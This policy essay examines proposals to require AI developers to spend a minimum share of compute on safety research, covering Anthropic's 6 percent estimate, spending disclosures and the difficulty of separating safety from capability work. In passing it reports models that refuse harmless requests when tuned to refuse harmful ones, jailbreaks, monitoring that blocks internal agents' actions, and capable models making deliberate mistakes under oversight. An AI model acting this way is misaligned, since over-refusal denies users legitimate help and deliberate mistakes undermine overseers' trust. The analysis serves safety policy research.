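Developers also need different amounts of safety research. A company that trains the most capable models and lets them act on their own probably needs much more than one that adapts an older model to answer customers' questions. Of two companies with equally capable models, one might need less research to reach the same level of safety because it chose a slower design whose reasoning people can follow. Under a uniform share, it would get no credit for that choice. Its safety share could even look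 worse, because the extra chips needed to run the slower design for customers would count as customer compute.

The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that its proposal to hold capability research to a constant share of compute would gain most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak. It would rather have that time later, when the dangers are greater and the models can help more with safety research. In principle, it prefers its proposed ceiling on risk, with independent experts estimating the risk. Such a ceiling could reward a safer design and allow faster progress where the evidence of safety was strong.

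It nevertheless lists advantages of a simple minimum share. Companies would press the experts for low estimates, and a government could use a subjective assessment to punish a company it disliked. A minimum share is the same for every company, and misuse of compute is easier to prove than a biased judgement.

Competition strengthens the case for a rough minimum. A developer that moves chips to safety on its own may fall behind its rivals, but if all developers have to do the same, none falls behind for that reason. For this purpose, applying the same minimum to every developer matters more than setting it at exactly the right level. The OpenAI case illustrates the problem with leaving the decision to each company. If Kahn's sources are right, executives refused the team's requests even though the company had made a public promise to the team, which at first also had a cofounder to argue for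 it.

This argument applies only to competitors under the same rule. An American minimum would not bind Chinese developers, which the AI Futures Project estimates are 4 to 8 months behind American ones. It thinks they would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped entirely, so a strict American rule might provide useful time but could not last indefinitely on its own.

The case for a rough minimum also weakens as the minimum rises. A 5 percent minimum would do little damage if it were wrong, but the developer in Gan's example already meets it, so the rule would change little beyond requiring it to publish more. A 25 percent minimum would change much more and do far more damage if it were wrong. Gan finds that a constant share loses little even when regulators set it before they know how safety research works, unless that research also advances capability. The AI Futures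 Project would start at about 5 percent and raise the minimum once the compute seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress. Someone would have to judge when that had happened, which would bring back some of the discretion that a fixed share is meant to avoid.

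## How much AI developers now devote to safety

Anthropic appears to be the only leading developer that has published an estimate of the share of its research resources that currently goes to safety. It found that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research compute in one week of July 2026. If that week was typical, Anthropic would have to raise that share more than fivefold to give safety a third of its research compute. Outsiders can estimate other developers' total spending and count their papers, but they can't tell from either how much safety research those developers do.

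### Anthropic's 6 percent

The estimate comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that the public track how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and how developers divide their compute. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that safety's share was 12 percent for research that AI systems carried out themselves. Safety's share of the remaining research compute must therefore have been below 6 percent.

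Anthropic sorted its own work into safety and capability, and counted compute that advanced both equally as capability compute. It called the resulting safety share conservative for this reason, but how conservative it is depends on the amount of mixed work. If mixed work took 10 percent of research compute, counting half of it as safety would raise the safety share from 6 to 11 percent. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these, which would give them a chance to check how it sorted the work.

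A single week is also a small sample. If a large training run doubled the research compute in use while safety researchers kept the same number of chips, a safety share of 6 percent would fall to 3 percent. The July figure is the first in a series that Anthropic intends to continue, so it cannot show whether the share is rising or falling.

Press reports have confused the figures. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that 6 to 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which changes both the numerator and the denominator. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), which gives the dates as 13 to 20 July, described the 12 percent as the share of research compute used by AI-run research. Soni's account is more likely correct, since Business Today's *Anthropic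 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* agrees with it.

### What Anthropic spends on compute

Anthropic's accounts make it possible to convert the 6 percent into a share of all compute. The company applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, according to *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). Its registration statement, the disclosure document for investors, reports compute spending. The table's figures come from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), which estimated the amounts for free access and for research and internal use.

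| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
| Paying customers' share, at most | 44% | 27% |

In 2025, at most 38 percent of spending (not of chips) went to serving paying customers, according to Gan. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and customers.

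The accounts don't list safety spending separately, but they allow a rough estimate. If 6 percent of the $5.93 billion went to safety, Anthropic spent about $360 million on safety compute in half a year, or 4 percent of its total compute bill. This assumes that one week in July resembled the six months before it. It also treats all internal use as research, although some of it may be ordinary office work. The estimate leaves out safety researchers' pay.

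On these figures, Anthropic would fall just short of the AI Futures Project's proposed starting minimum of 5 percent of all compute. Gan's hypothetical developer gives safety 9 percent of research compute, a somewhat larger share than Anthropic gave in July. To give safety a third of its research compute, Anthropic would have had to spend about $2 billion on safety compute in the half-year, $1.6 billion more than it is estimated to have spent.

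The safety share depends as much on the date of the spending total as on which total is used. Anthropic's spending on research compute grew almost fivefold in a year, so the same $360 million would have been 30 percent of it in the first half of 2025. Suppose a developer with similar growth had promised safety a third of its early 2025 research compute, in a pledge like OpenAI's, which covered compute "secured to date". A year later, it could almost have met that promise by devoting 6 percent of its research compute to safety.

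Safety's share of all compute can also change even if the developer's research priorities stay the same. Research and internal use took about 52 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 66 percent a year later. If safety had received a constant 6 percent of research compute, its share of all compute would have risen from 3.1 to 4 percent because the share spent on serving customers fell.

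### What other developers disclose

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing and spending, has broken down the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The table converts Epoch's figures into percentages of each company's total costs. Epoch could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other costs.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
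|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |

The Chinese figures are more reliable because both companies had to publish detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. For Anthropic, Epoch relied on press reports of the company's projections, which turned out to be close. Epoch's two compute figures for 2025 total $6.8 billion, while the registration statement gives $7.3 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

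None of the three breakdowns lists safety spending separately, but they show how much a company's safety share would depend on whether a regulator measured it against research compute or all compute. The choice would make little difference for Z.ai, where research took 95 percent of compute spending. At Anthropic, where research took about 60 percent in Epoch's figures, safety's share of research compute would be about two-thirds higher than its share of all compute.

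For the other large developers, even total compute is known only from estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. A safety share of 5 percent would have meant the equivalent of about 85,000 chips at OpenAI and 30,000 to 35,000 at xAI.

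Google DeepMind and Meta are harder to assess because Google and Meta also use AI chips for other work, such as recommending posts and advertisements or, in Google's case, renting computing to other firms. Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, and Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used slightly less than half of them. If so, Google could more than double its reported safety share by measuring the same work against DeepMind's compute instead of its own total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* has since extended these estimates, but it combines research, training and service to customers, so it does not give a separate figure for safety either.

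OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developers do not seem to have published anything comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent. OpenAI gave no current figure when it reaffirmed its 20 percent pledge in 2024.

### Counting papers and posts

Papers are easier to count because anyone can read them. Researchers had a language model read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine-learning conferences. The model classified 2,328, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety research. Safety's share grew from 0.3 percent in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 8.3 percent in 2026 (999 of 11,979), although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

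Safety's share of accepted papers rose 25-fold from 2019 to 2026, but the number of safety papers rose 111-fold, because the conferences accepted more than four times as many papers overall.

The total depends on which subjects count as safety. The largest, with 657 papers, is interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Without it, safety's share for the whole period falls from 4.2 to 3 percent. Some subjects that safety researchers consider important barely appear. Only 9 papers are about control, ways to prevent harm from a model that may be working against the people who run it. A model reading only abstracts will also misclassify some papers.

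Most of these papers did not come from the leading developers. Researchers at Google DeepMind contributed to 107 of them, at OpenAI to 74 and at Anthropic to 51, which together make up at most about a tenth of the total. The 8.3 percent figure is therefore mainly evidence about academic research. It also omits work that developers release as reports or blog posts, or do not publish at all.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers 59 posts by OpenAI, 86 by Anthropic and 233 papers by Google DeepMind, up to the end of 2025. Its author had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety, then estimated how safety's share had changed over time. It rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three.

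The author cautions that the Anthropic result may only mean that the company started to publish more about its products, without doing any less safety research. Levels are not comparable between companies, because a blog post on a company's front page differs from an entry in an index of papers. The numbers are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post could change a typical year's share by 17 percentage points.

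### Counting people and money

Staff figures would help capture safety research that relies more on human expertise, which Anthropic itself gave as a reason compute is an imperfect measure, according to Business Today. But the leading developers do not seem to publish how many full-time equivalents work on safety or how they count them. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to thezvi, who took the number from the registration statement. That number includes everyone from researchers to sales staff, so at best it could serve as the total for calculating the share who work on safety.

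The share of a developer's spending that goes to safety depends on both compute and staff. Suppose a developer with Z.ai's costs gives safety 6 percent of its research compute and 20 percent of its staff time. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff, so safety would get about $11 million of compute and $14 million of pay, or 10 percent of the combined total. The developer could truthfully report a safety share of 6, 10 or 20 percent, depending on whether it measured compute, total spending or staff time.

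Safety's share of a developer's published papers could also differ from its share of the budget. A mathematical argument about safety may need almost no chips, while a single experiment on a large model can use thousands, and each may result in one paper. Papers also appear months after the work, and companies have commercial reasons to keep capability results secret. If a developer published all its safety research but little of its capability research, counting its papers would greatly overstate the share of its budget spent on safety.

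### What counts as safety work

The measures also differ because they include different activities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a November 2026 proposal by Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, gives an invented example of the disclosure that developers might publish every two weeks. In it, capability research takes 64 percent of all compute, customers take 21 percent, research with minimal effect on capability takes 4 percent, classifiers that check for misuse take 4 percent, and 7 percent is idle.

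In the example, research with minimal effect on capability uses about 6 percent of research compute, close to Anthropic's estimate for safety. It uses 4 percent of all compute, or 8 percent with the misuse classifiers included. Dean and Larsen count any work that helps capability as capability research, even if it also helps safety. This appears stricter than Anthropic's method, so Anthropic's share would probably be lower under their rule.

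Monitoring a developer's own AI agents raises the same problem. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and the company screened every action before an agent carried it out. According to Soni, the company blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month, or more than 21,000. Human reviewers received about 50 high-priority cases a week. Most of this screening would not count as research under the Frascati Manual.

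Security work is harder to classify. Suppose a developer with 5,300 employees moves 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If it counts them all as safety staff, its safety share of staff rises by 2.8 percentage points. If it counts only safety research, that share does not change, and its safety shares of compute and papers would hardly change either. Some of the engineers might stop criminals from stealing a dangerous model, while others would keep the service from crashing, which customers already pay for.

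Some safety measures use no research compute. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. If the chips reserved for that model stood idle or served customers in the meantime, research compute would fall and the safety share would rise without any new safety research. If Anthropic used them for other capability research, the delay would not affect the share.

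## Telling safety research from capability research

Anthropic had to decide which projects counted as safety work before it could estimate that such work used 6 percent of its research compute. Every safety share depends on decisions like this. A developer or regulator could classify projects by the researchers' purpose, the topic, the team doing the work, or the work's measured effect on AI models. These tests can give different results even for a fairly simple project.

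Suppose researchers train a language model to report how confident it is in its answers. When it reports 70 percent confidence, it should be right about 70 percent of the time. This property, called calibration, could help people notice when not to rely on the model.

### Four possible tests

Under a purpose test, the calibration project counts as safety research if the researchers are trying to prevent serious harm, but not if they only want fewer customer complaints, even if the code is the same. The test counts well-meant projects that mostly make models more capable and excludes commercial work that happens to prevent harm. Auditors cannot observe motives, and once a developer has to meet a spending share, its researchers will quickly learn to describe their purpose in terms that qualify.

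An auditor could look instead at what a project sets out to prove. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream AI research demonstrates a system's abilities, while alignment research has to show that nobody can make the system behave in certain ways. A model that passes 99.9 percent of trials is a good result for a capability researcher, but a safety researcher wants to know about the other 0.1 percent. A plan to search for the worst failures is harder to fake than a statement of good intentions. But this version of the test would exclude exploratory work that does not yet try to rule anything out, such as studying how a model stores facts.

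A topic test counts a project as safety research if its subject is on an approved list. It suits people who count papers, because they can apply it to titles and abstracts. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, with a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 papers left, 44.6 percent matched only safety keywords, 45.9 percent matched only ethics keywords, and 9.5 percent matched both. The two fields evidently use different words, but that doesn't mean keywords could separate safety from capability research at a company that benefits from describing its work in safety terms.

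The result also depends on who writes the list. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted machine-learning papers and found less safety research than an earlier classification of papers from overlapping venues, because the earlier one included robustness and explainability. The two classifications agreed closely on which papers were about ethics. Calibration, for example, could easily be on one list and missing from another.

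A team test counts all of the safety team's work as safety research and excludes safety work by everyone else. It is probably the easiest test to audit, since a company has to know who works in which team and can track the chips each team uses. But when OpenAI disbanded its superintelligence team and moved the researchers into other groups, a strict team test would have recorded a fall in safety research even if they had all continued the same projects. A developer could also raise its safety share immediately by moving a capability group under the head of safety.

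*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem in published research, which it calls "safety by association". Readers tend to accept a paper by a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety research, even when they would consider it ordinary capability work if someone else had written it.

An effect test classifies research by how it changed the models. The calibration project counts as safety research if models became better calibrated without becoming much more capable. This test is closest to what the public cares about, but it gives results only after the developer has spent the money. It is also hard to apply to failed experiments, which change no model but still count as research under the Frascati Manual.

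### Differential progress

The effect test is based on differential progress, the idea that safety research should improve safety more than it improves general ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about steering technology this way in 2002. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) turned the idea into a standard for AI researchers.

Hendrycks and Mazeika compare two ways of improving a model. Suppose the original model scores 50 on a safety test and 60 on a test of general ability. Two researchers each raise the safety score to 60, but the first leaves general ability at 60 while the second raises it to 70. Both can report the same safety gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the second researcher's extra 10 points of ability a capabilities externality. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control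 of it, so the second researcher may not have reduced the total risk.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how a method affects both a safety goal and general capability. Under their looser standard, a method should improve the balance between safety and capability, so a large safety gain can outweigh a small capability gain. Under their stricter standard, it should add almost no general capability. Anyone setting a safety share would have to choose between the two, because a method that greatly improves safety and slightly improves capability meets only the looser standard.

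Capability research can help safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data before any specialised training. Pretraining makes models more accurate, but also more robust and easier to monitor. A test based only on safety benefits would therefore count some of the most important capability research as safety research.

Some researchers object that they need to advance capabilities to study the dangers of more capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems can be studied without advancing capabilities, and that safety researchers can use the capabilities that others develop anyway. This reply works well for a safety team at a leading developer, which can study the models its colleagues build, but less well for research on supervising a kind of system that nobody has built yet.

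### How *Safetywashing* measured the overlap

Safetywashing means presenting capability improvements as safety progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues studied how easily safety benchmarks allow this. Most of the group works at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit where Hendrycks also works. A benchmark is a standard test that researchers run on many models. If more capable models nearly always do better on a safety benchmark, a developer can raise its score just by building a more capable model.

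The researchers began with a matrix of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each capability benchmark. They used 27 base models, which have only been pretrained, and 26 chat models, which developers have also trained to follow instructions. The 12 benchmarks covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The researchers rescaled each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate.

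Next, they reduced each row to one number using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most (the first principal component). Models that do well on one capability benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this combination works as a general capability score. For a matrix *B* and weights *PC₁*, the score of model *i* is (*B · PC₁*)ᵢ. Among chat models, Llama-3 70B scored 4.58 and a tiny version of Qwen-1.5 scored −7.56. The first component accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation among chat models and 78.3 percent among base models.

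Finally, they calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, after reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant a safer model. This measure uses only the order of the models. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.8, or 80 percent. Identical rankings give 100 percent and reversed rankings give −100 percent.

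The table shows some of the results for chat models. The calibration figure is the correlation with accuracy on one knowledge test, rather than with the full capability score.

| Benchmark or measure | What a better score is meant to show | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
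| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| RMS calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attacks | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

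The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so MT-Bench correlated more closely with general capability than capability benchmarks typically did with each other. MT-Bench's correlation with the compute used to train each model was 79.8 percent. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40 percent as low and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability.

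The hypothetical calibration project could pass or fail an effect test depending on which measure of calibration the developer reported. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. A model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time is also perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0.09 because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure that isolates calibration.

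Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capability does not show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero but would not measure safety. WMDP's correlation is strongly negative because more capable models know more that could help someone make a biological weapon, so a developer cannot improve a model's score simply by making it more capable.

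Hendrycks and Mazeika found that more accurate image models were generally better at anomaly detection (noticing unusual inputs or behaviour), but that some methods improved detection without much gain in accuracy. A high correlation across models can show that a benchmark score is weak evidence of safety progress, but it cannot show whether a particular project using that benchmark is safety or capability research.

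Even so, Ren and colleagues give a reason to avoid safety problems where progress closely tracks capability. If larger models will solve a problem anyway, researchers may do more good by working on one that will persist. For a spending rule, research on the first kind of problem has low additionality, because much of the benefit would have come without it.

### Later tests of the method

The models in *Safetywashing* are now several generations old. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the study in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They dropped eight benchmarks because the models' scores were too similar or answer formatting had distorted the rankings. Among the rest, rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability rankings than to one another.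 For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the relationship with capability was negative. The main results were similar for models released before and after October 2024, so the overlap was not limited to early chat models.

One of their examples shows how a safety test can measure reasoning. In a benchmark called BBQ, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result developers publish for a new commercial model.

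Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's scoring method could matter more than its subject. Two benchmarks that both used a language model to grade free-form answers tended to rank models similarly, even if one tested safety and the other capability. Two benchmarks can therefore have a low correlation partly because their scoring methods differ. The researchers caution that safety benchmarks may also disagree because safety has many parts, which would not make any of the benchmarks a bad test.

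Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, showed that correlations from a few models can be badly misleading. They studied R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Across their first nine models, the ability to recognise harmless records had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on a test of academic knowledge. When they used 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. A single developer rarely has 20 comparable models, so a regulator could not safely rely on correlations among one company's models.

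R-Judge's official score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with the same knowledge test. F1 gives credit for identifying unsafe records but no direct credit for identifying harmless ones. A model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, better than five of the 21 models with usable answers. Whether the benchmark appears to measure capability therefore depends on the choice of score.

Refusing to help with harmful requests seems easier to separate from capability. Wang and colleagues controlled for academic knowledge and found a correlation of 0.72 between a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks and another test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a developer could raise a model's safety score by making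 it too cautious to be useful.

Researchers who develop safety methods often check for side effects on only a few abilities. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested methods against ten known failures and checked whether the models kept their abilities in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. It acknowledges that the methods may have harmed other abilities. Such checks can also miss improvements in other abilities, which matter at least as much when deciding what counts toward a safety share. For example, a method that made models much better at programming could pass these checks and be counted as pure safety research.

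### Seven hard cases

The table applies the four tests to typical projects. "In" means a test would usually count the work as safety research, and "out" means it usually would not. The entries are judgements, and particular projects could easily be classified differently.

| Work | Purpose | Topic | Team | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Mixed | Usually in | Varies | Often out |
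| Interpretability | Usually in | Depends on the list | Usually in | Unknown |
| Scalable oversight | In | In | In | Out on common benchmarks |
| Robustness | Mixed | Depends on the list | Varies | In for jailbreaks, out for some older tests |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | In | In | Usually in | In if used only for testing |
| Monitoring | In | In | Varies | Usually in |
| Information security | Mixed | Often out | Usually out | Benefit hard to measure |

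In training from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. But people also prefer answers that are correct and well written, so the training also makes the model more useful, as Hendrycks and Mazeika point out. The high correlation for MT-Bench supports their concern. An effect test could still count feedback training as safety research if it targeted a narrow safety problem, such as honesty about mistakes, and barely changed general ability.

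Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Its purpose is a strong argument for counting it as safety research, since people will need some such method if AI systems become much more capable than humans. But the two benchmarks that Ren and colleagues tested, QuALITY and a set of hard science questions called GPQA, had correlations of 88.8 and 77.7 percent with capability. Ren and colleagues also say that people increasingly use the term for methods that improve models' mathematics. The tests in the table conflict most sharply here, because three would count the work as safety research and the fourth would exclude much of it. The benchmarks may be at fault. A better one would measure whether a supervisor can catch a capable model's deliberate mistakes, instead of whether the supervised model answers more questions correctly.

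There is too little evidence to classify interpretability research with confidence. *Safetywashing* did not cover it because the field had no well-established benchmarks. The same tools might help researchers find the part of a model responsible for deception, which could help to prevent it, and find out why a model wastes computation, which could help engineers build a cheaper one. Because the field is large, leaving it out or counting it in full could change many developers' shares.

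Robustness means that a model keeps working as intended under unusual or hostile conditions. An effect test is better than a topic test here because it can separate robustness measures that rise with general capability from those that don't. Scores on ANLI, a set of language questions chosen to fool older models, had a correlation of 81.5 percent with capability, while resistance to jailbreaks had correlations between −28 and −43 percent. A developer that improved its ANLI score by training a larger model would therefore have weak evidence of safety progress.

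Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Testing a model does not make it more capable, so these evaluations easily meet most criteria for safety research. They become a problem if developers start using the results to guide training. For example, an evaluation of how well a model conducts AI research can warn of danger, but a capability team can also easily use it to measure progress.

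Monitoring means checking for misuse or misbehaviour while people are using a model. It has a clear safety purpose and usually leaves the model's abilities unchanged, but it can affect capability indirectly. If better monitoring makes a developer confident enough to let thousands more AI agents write code, capability research may speed up, and no test of the monitored model would show that gain.

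Information security, unlike training from human feedback, does not make a model more capable, but it could prevent a serious harm, the theft of a dangerous model. Topic and team tests would often exclude it because it also protects ordinary trade secrets and usually belongs to a security department. Its benefit would also be hard to measure with an effect test, because the benefit is a theft that does not happen.

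### How far raters agree

People or machines still have to apply a written definition. *Whose Safety?* gave two language models from different developers the same instructions, titles and abstracts. The models first decided whether to keep each paper as safety or ethics research. They agreed on 85 percent of papers, but because 77 percent of the papers passed this step, they would often have agreed by chance.

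Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. Raters who agree no more often than chance score 0, and raters who always agree score 1. The two models scored only 0.46, which implies that chance would have produced about 72 percent agreement. Another statistic, which is less sensitive to a dominant category, gave 0.79. The models' ratings clearly had much in common, but they differed on about one paper in seven.

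Human experts did somewhat better on a different task. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), two cognitive scientists reviewed 50 papers and reached a kappa of 0.70 on which kinds of AI capability each paper covered. Separating safety from capability is probably harder, because one project can be both. No published study seems to measure how well raters agree on a developer's internal projects. Those raters would have more information than an abstract provides, but they might also work for the company whose spending share they were measuring.

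Small classification errors distort the reported share of safety research most when the true share is low, as it probably is at developers now. Suppose 5 percent of a developer's research is safety research and raters classify 95 percent of each kind correctly. They will correctly label 4.75 percent of the total as safety and wrongly add another 4.75 percent from capability research. The reported share will be 9.5 percent, almost twice the true figure, and half of it will be capability work. If the true share were one third, the same raters would report 35 percent.

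### Capability spillover

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capability research. It expects most research to mix the two, and developers know far more about their own projects than any regulator does. It would prefer to make developers publish the work, which would give them less reason to disguise capability research as safety research. Gan similarly observes that telling the two kinds of research apart is harder than measuring compute.

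One reply is that a rule can work without a sharp line if it has clear central cases and an estimate of how much capability progress the safety work produces. Capability spillover is the capability progress that safety research produces as a by-product. A simple formula for it is:

*E = C + kS*

*E* is effective capability effort, *C* is capability effort and *S* is safety effort, all in the same unit, such as dollars or compute. The spillover rate, *k*, is 0 if safety research adds nothing to capability and 1 if a dollar of safety research advances capability as much as a dollar of capability research.

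The hypothetical developer with a $6 billion research budget could spend one-third of its research budget on safety by moving $1.7 billion from capability to safety or by adding $2.55 billion of new safety spending. The table shows the developer's effective capability effort in billions of dollars.

| Spillover rate *k* | Before | After moving money | After adding money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | 4.00 (−30%) | 5.70 (no change) |
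| 0.2 | 5.76 | 4.40 (−24%) | 6.27 (+9%) |
| 0.5 | 5.85 | 5.00 (−15%) | 7.13 (+22%) |
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 (no change) | 8.55 (+43%) |

If safety research has any spillover into capabilities, meeting the target with new money speeds up capability progress, while moving existing money from capability work to safety slows it if *k* is below 1.

Nobody seems to have measured *k* for an actual developer. Gan uses 0.2 when his model includes spillover. The AI Futures Project's figures, 5 percent of extra capability compute from a 25 percent safety share, also imply 0.2. Both values are assumptions, and they aren't independent, since Gan based much of his model on the AI Futures Project's example. The number matters a lot because, in Gan's model, a regulator gains more from learning whether spillover exists than from learning whether safety research is unusually unproductive.

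Some safety work can reduce capability, a loss researchers call a safety tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that developers are more likely to adopt methods with a low safety tax. Work that reduces capability would have a negative *k* in the formula. Developers have little commercial reason to fund it, so it is an especially good use of a safety share.

A single *k* also hides large differences between projects. If a developer spends $1 billion on training from human feedback with a *k* of 0.8 and $1 billion on monitoring with a *k* of 0, its average is 0.4. Once a rule counts both equally, the developer has a reason to choose more projects with a higher *k*. That would raise the average, so an estimate made before the rule took effect would be too low.

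The AI Futures Project suggests using auditors to keep the estimate current. They would check that the compute was going to safety research, then estimate how much the developer could gain by using any capability insights in its leading models. The government would adjust the required share based on that gain. Auditors could agree that a mixed project had made training cheaper even if they disagreed about whether to call it safety or capability research. They would find it harder to trace an idea that a safety researcher mentioned to a colleague, or one that became useful two years later.

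This approach is most convincing for a low minimum share. A developer could probably meet a 5 percent requirement with jailbreak defences, dangerous-capability evaluations and research on monitoring, which raise relatively few disputes. If the requirement were a third of a multibillion-dollar research budget, the developer might run out of good projects of those kinds and turn to work on human feedback and scalable oversight, where the spillover is probably larger and the estimate of *k* would matter most.

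## Rules for specifying and auditing a safety share

A law that only required AI developers to use 5 percent of their compute for safety research would be nearly unenforceable. Legislators would also have to decide which companies to cover, how to count compute, which computing jobs count as safety research, who may inspect the records, what happens to a developer that falls short, and how the percentage can change later. Each of these choices could give a developer a way to comply only on paper.

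### From the text of a rule to a penalty

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, worked through many of these choices for a different kind of law, which applies only once a model's development passes a cost or compute threshold. They would treat companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, so that two firms couldn't avoid the law by splitting a project. They would also set separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer can keep one low while the other is high. For example, human-written training data is expensive but needs no compute, while model-generated data is cheap but needs a lot.

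Under one proposal, developers would count all the compute behind a model, including the compute used to train earlier models that helped produce it. The widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs helped train V3. A developer required to spend a fixed share on safety would also have a reason to understate its total, because a smaller total would reduce the amount it had to spend.

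Measuring the safety share against all compute avoids some of these arguments. If it were measured against research compute, a developer could raise the share by counting capability work as customer service. The AI Futures Project describes a similar loophole in its own proposed minimum share of compute for customers, in which an outside company pays to use a model, generates training data with it and passes the data back to the developer. To prevent this, the group would make developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

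The rule should also specify the unit in which the share is measured. Suppose a developer has 100,000 new chips and 100,000 old ones that are a third as fast. If it gives safety researchers 50,000 of the old chips, they have 25 percent of the chips but only 12.5 percent of the processing capacity. The rule should also state the period over which the share is measured. A weekly minimum would penalise a developer for starting a large training run, while a yearly one would let it put off its safety work until December. A quarterly average seems a reasonable compromise.

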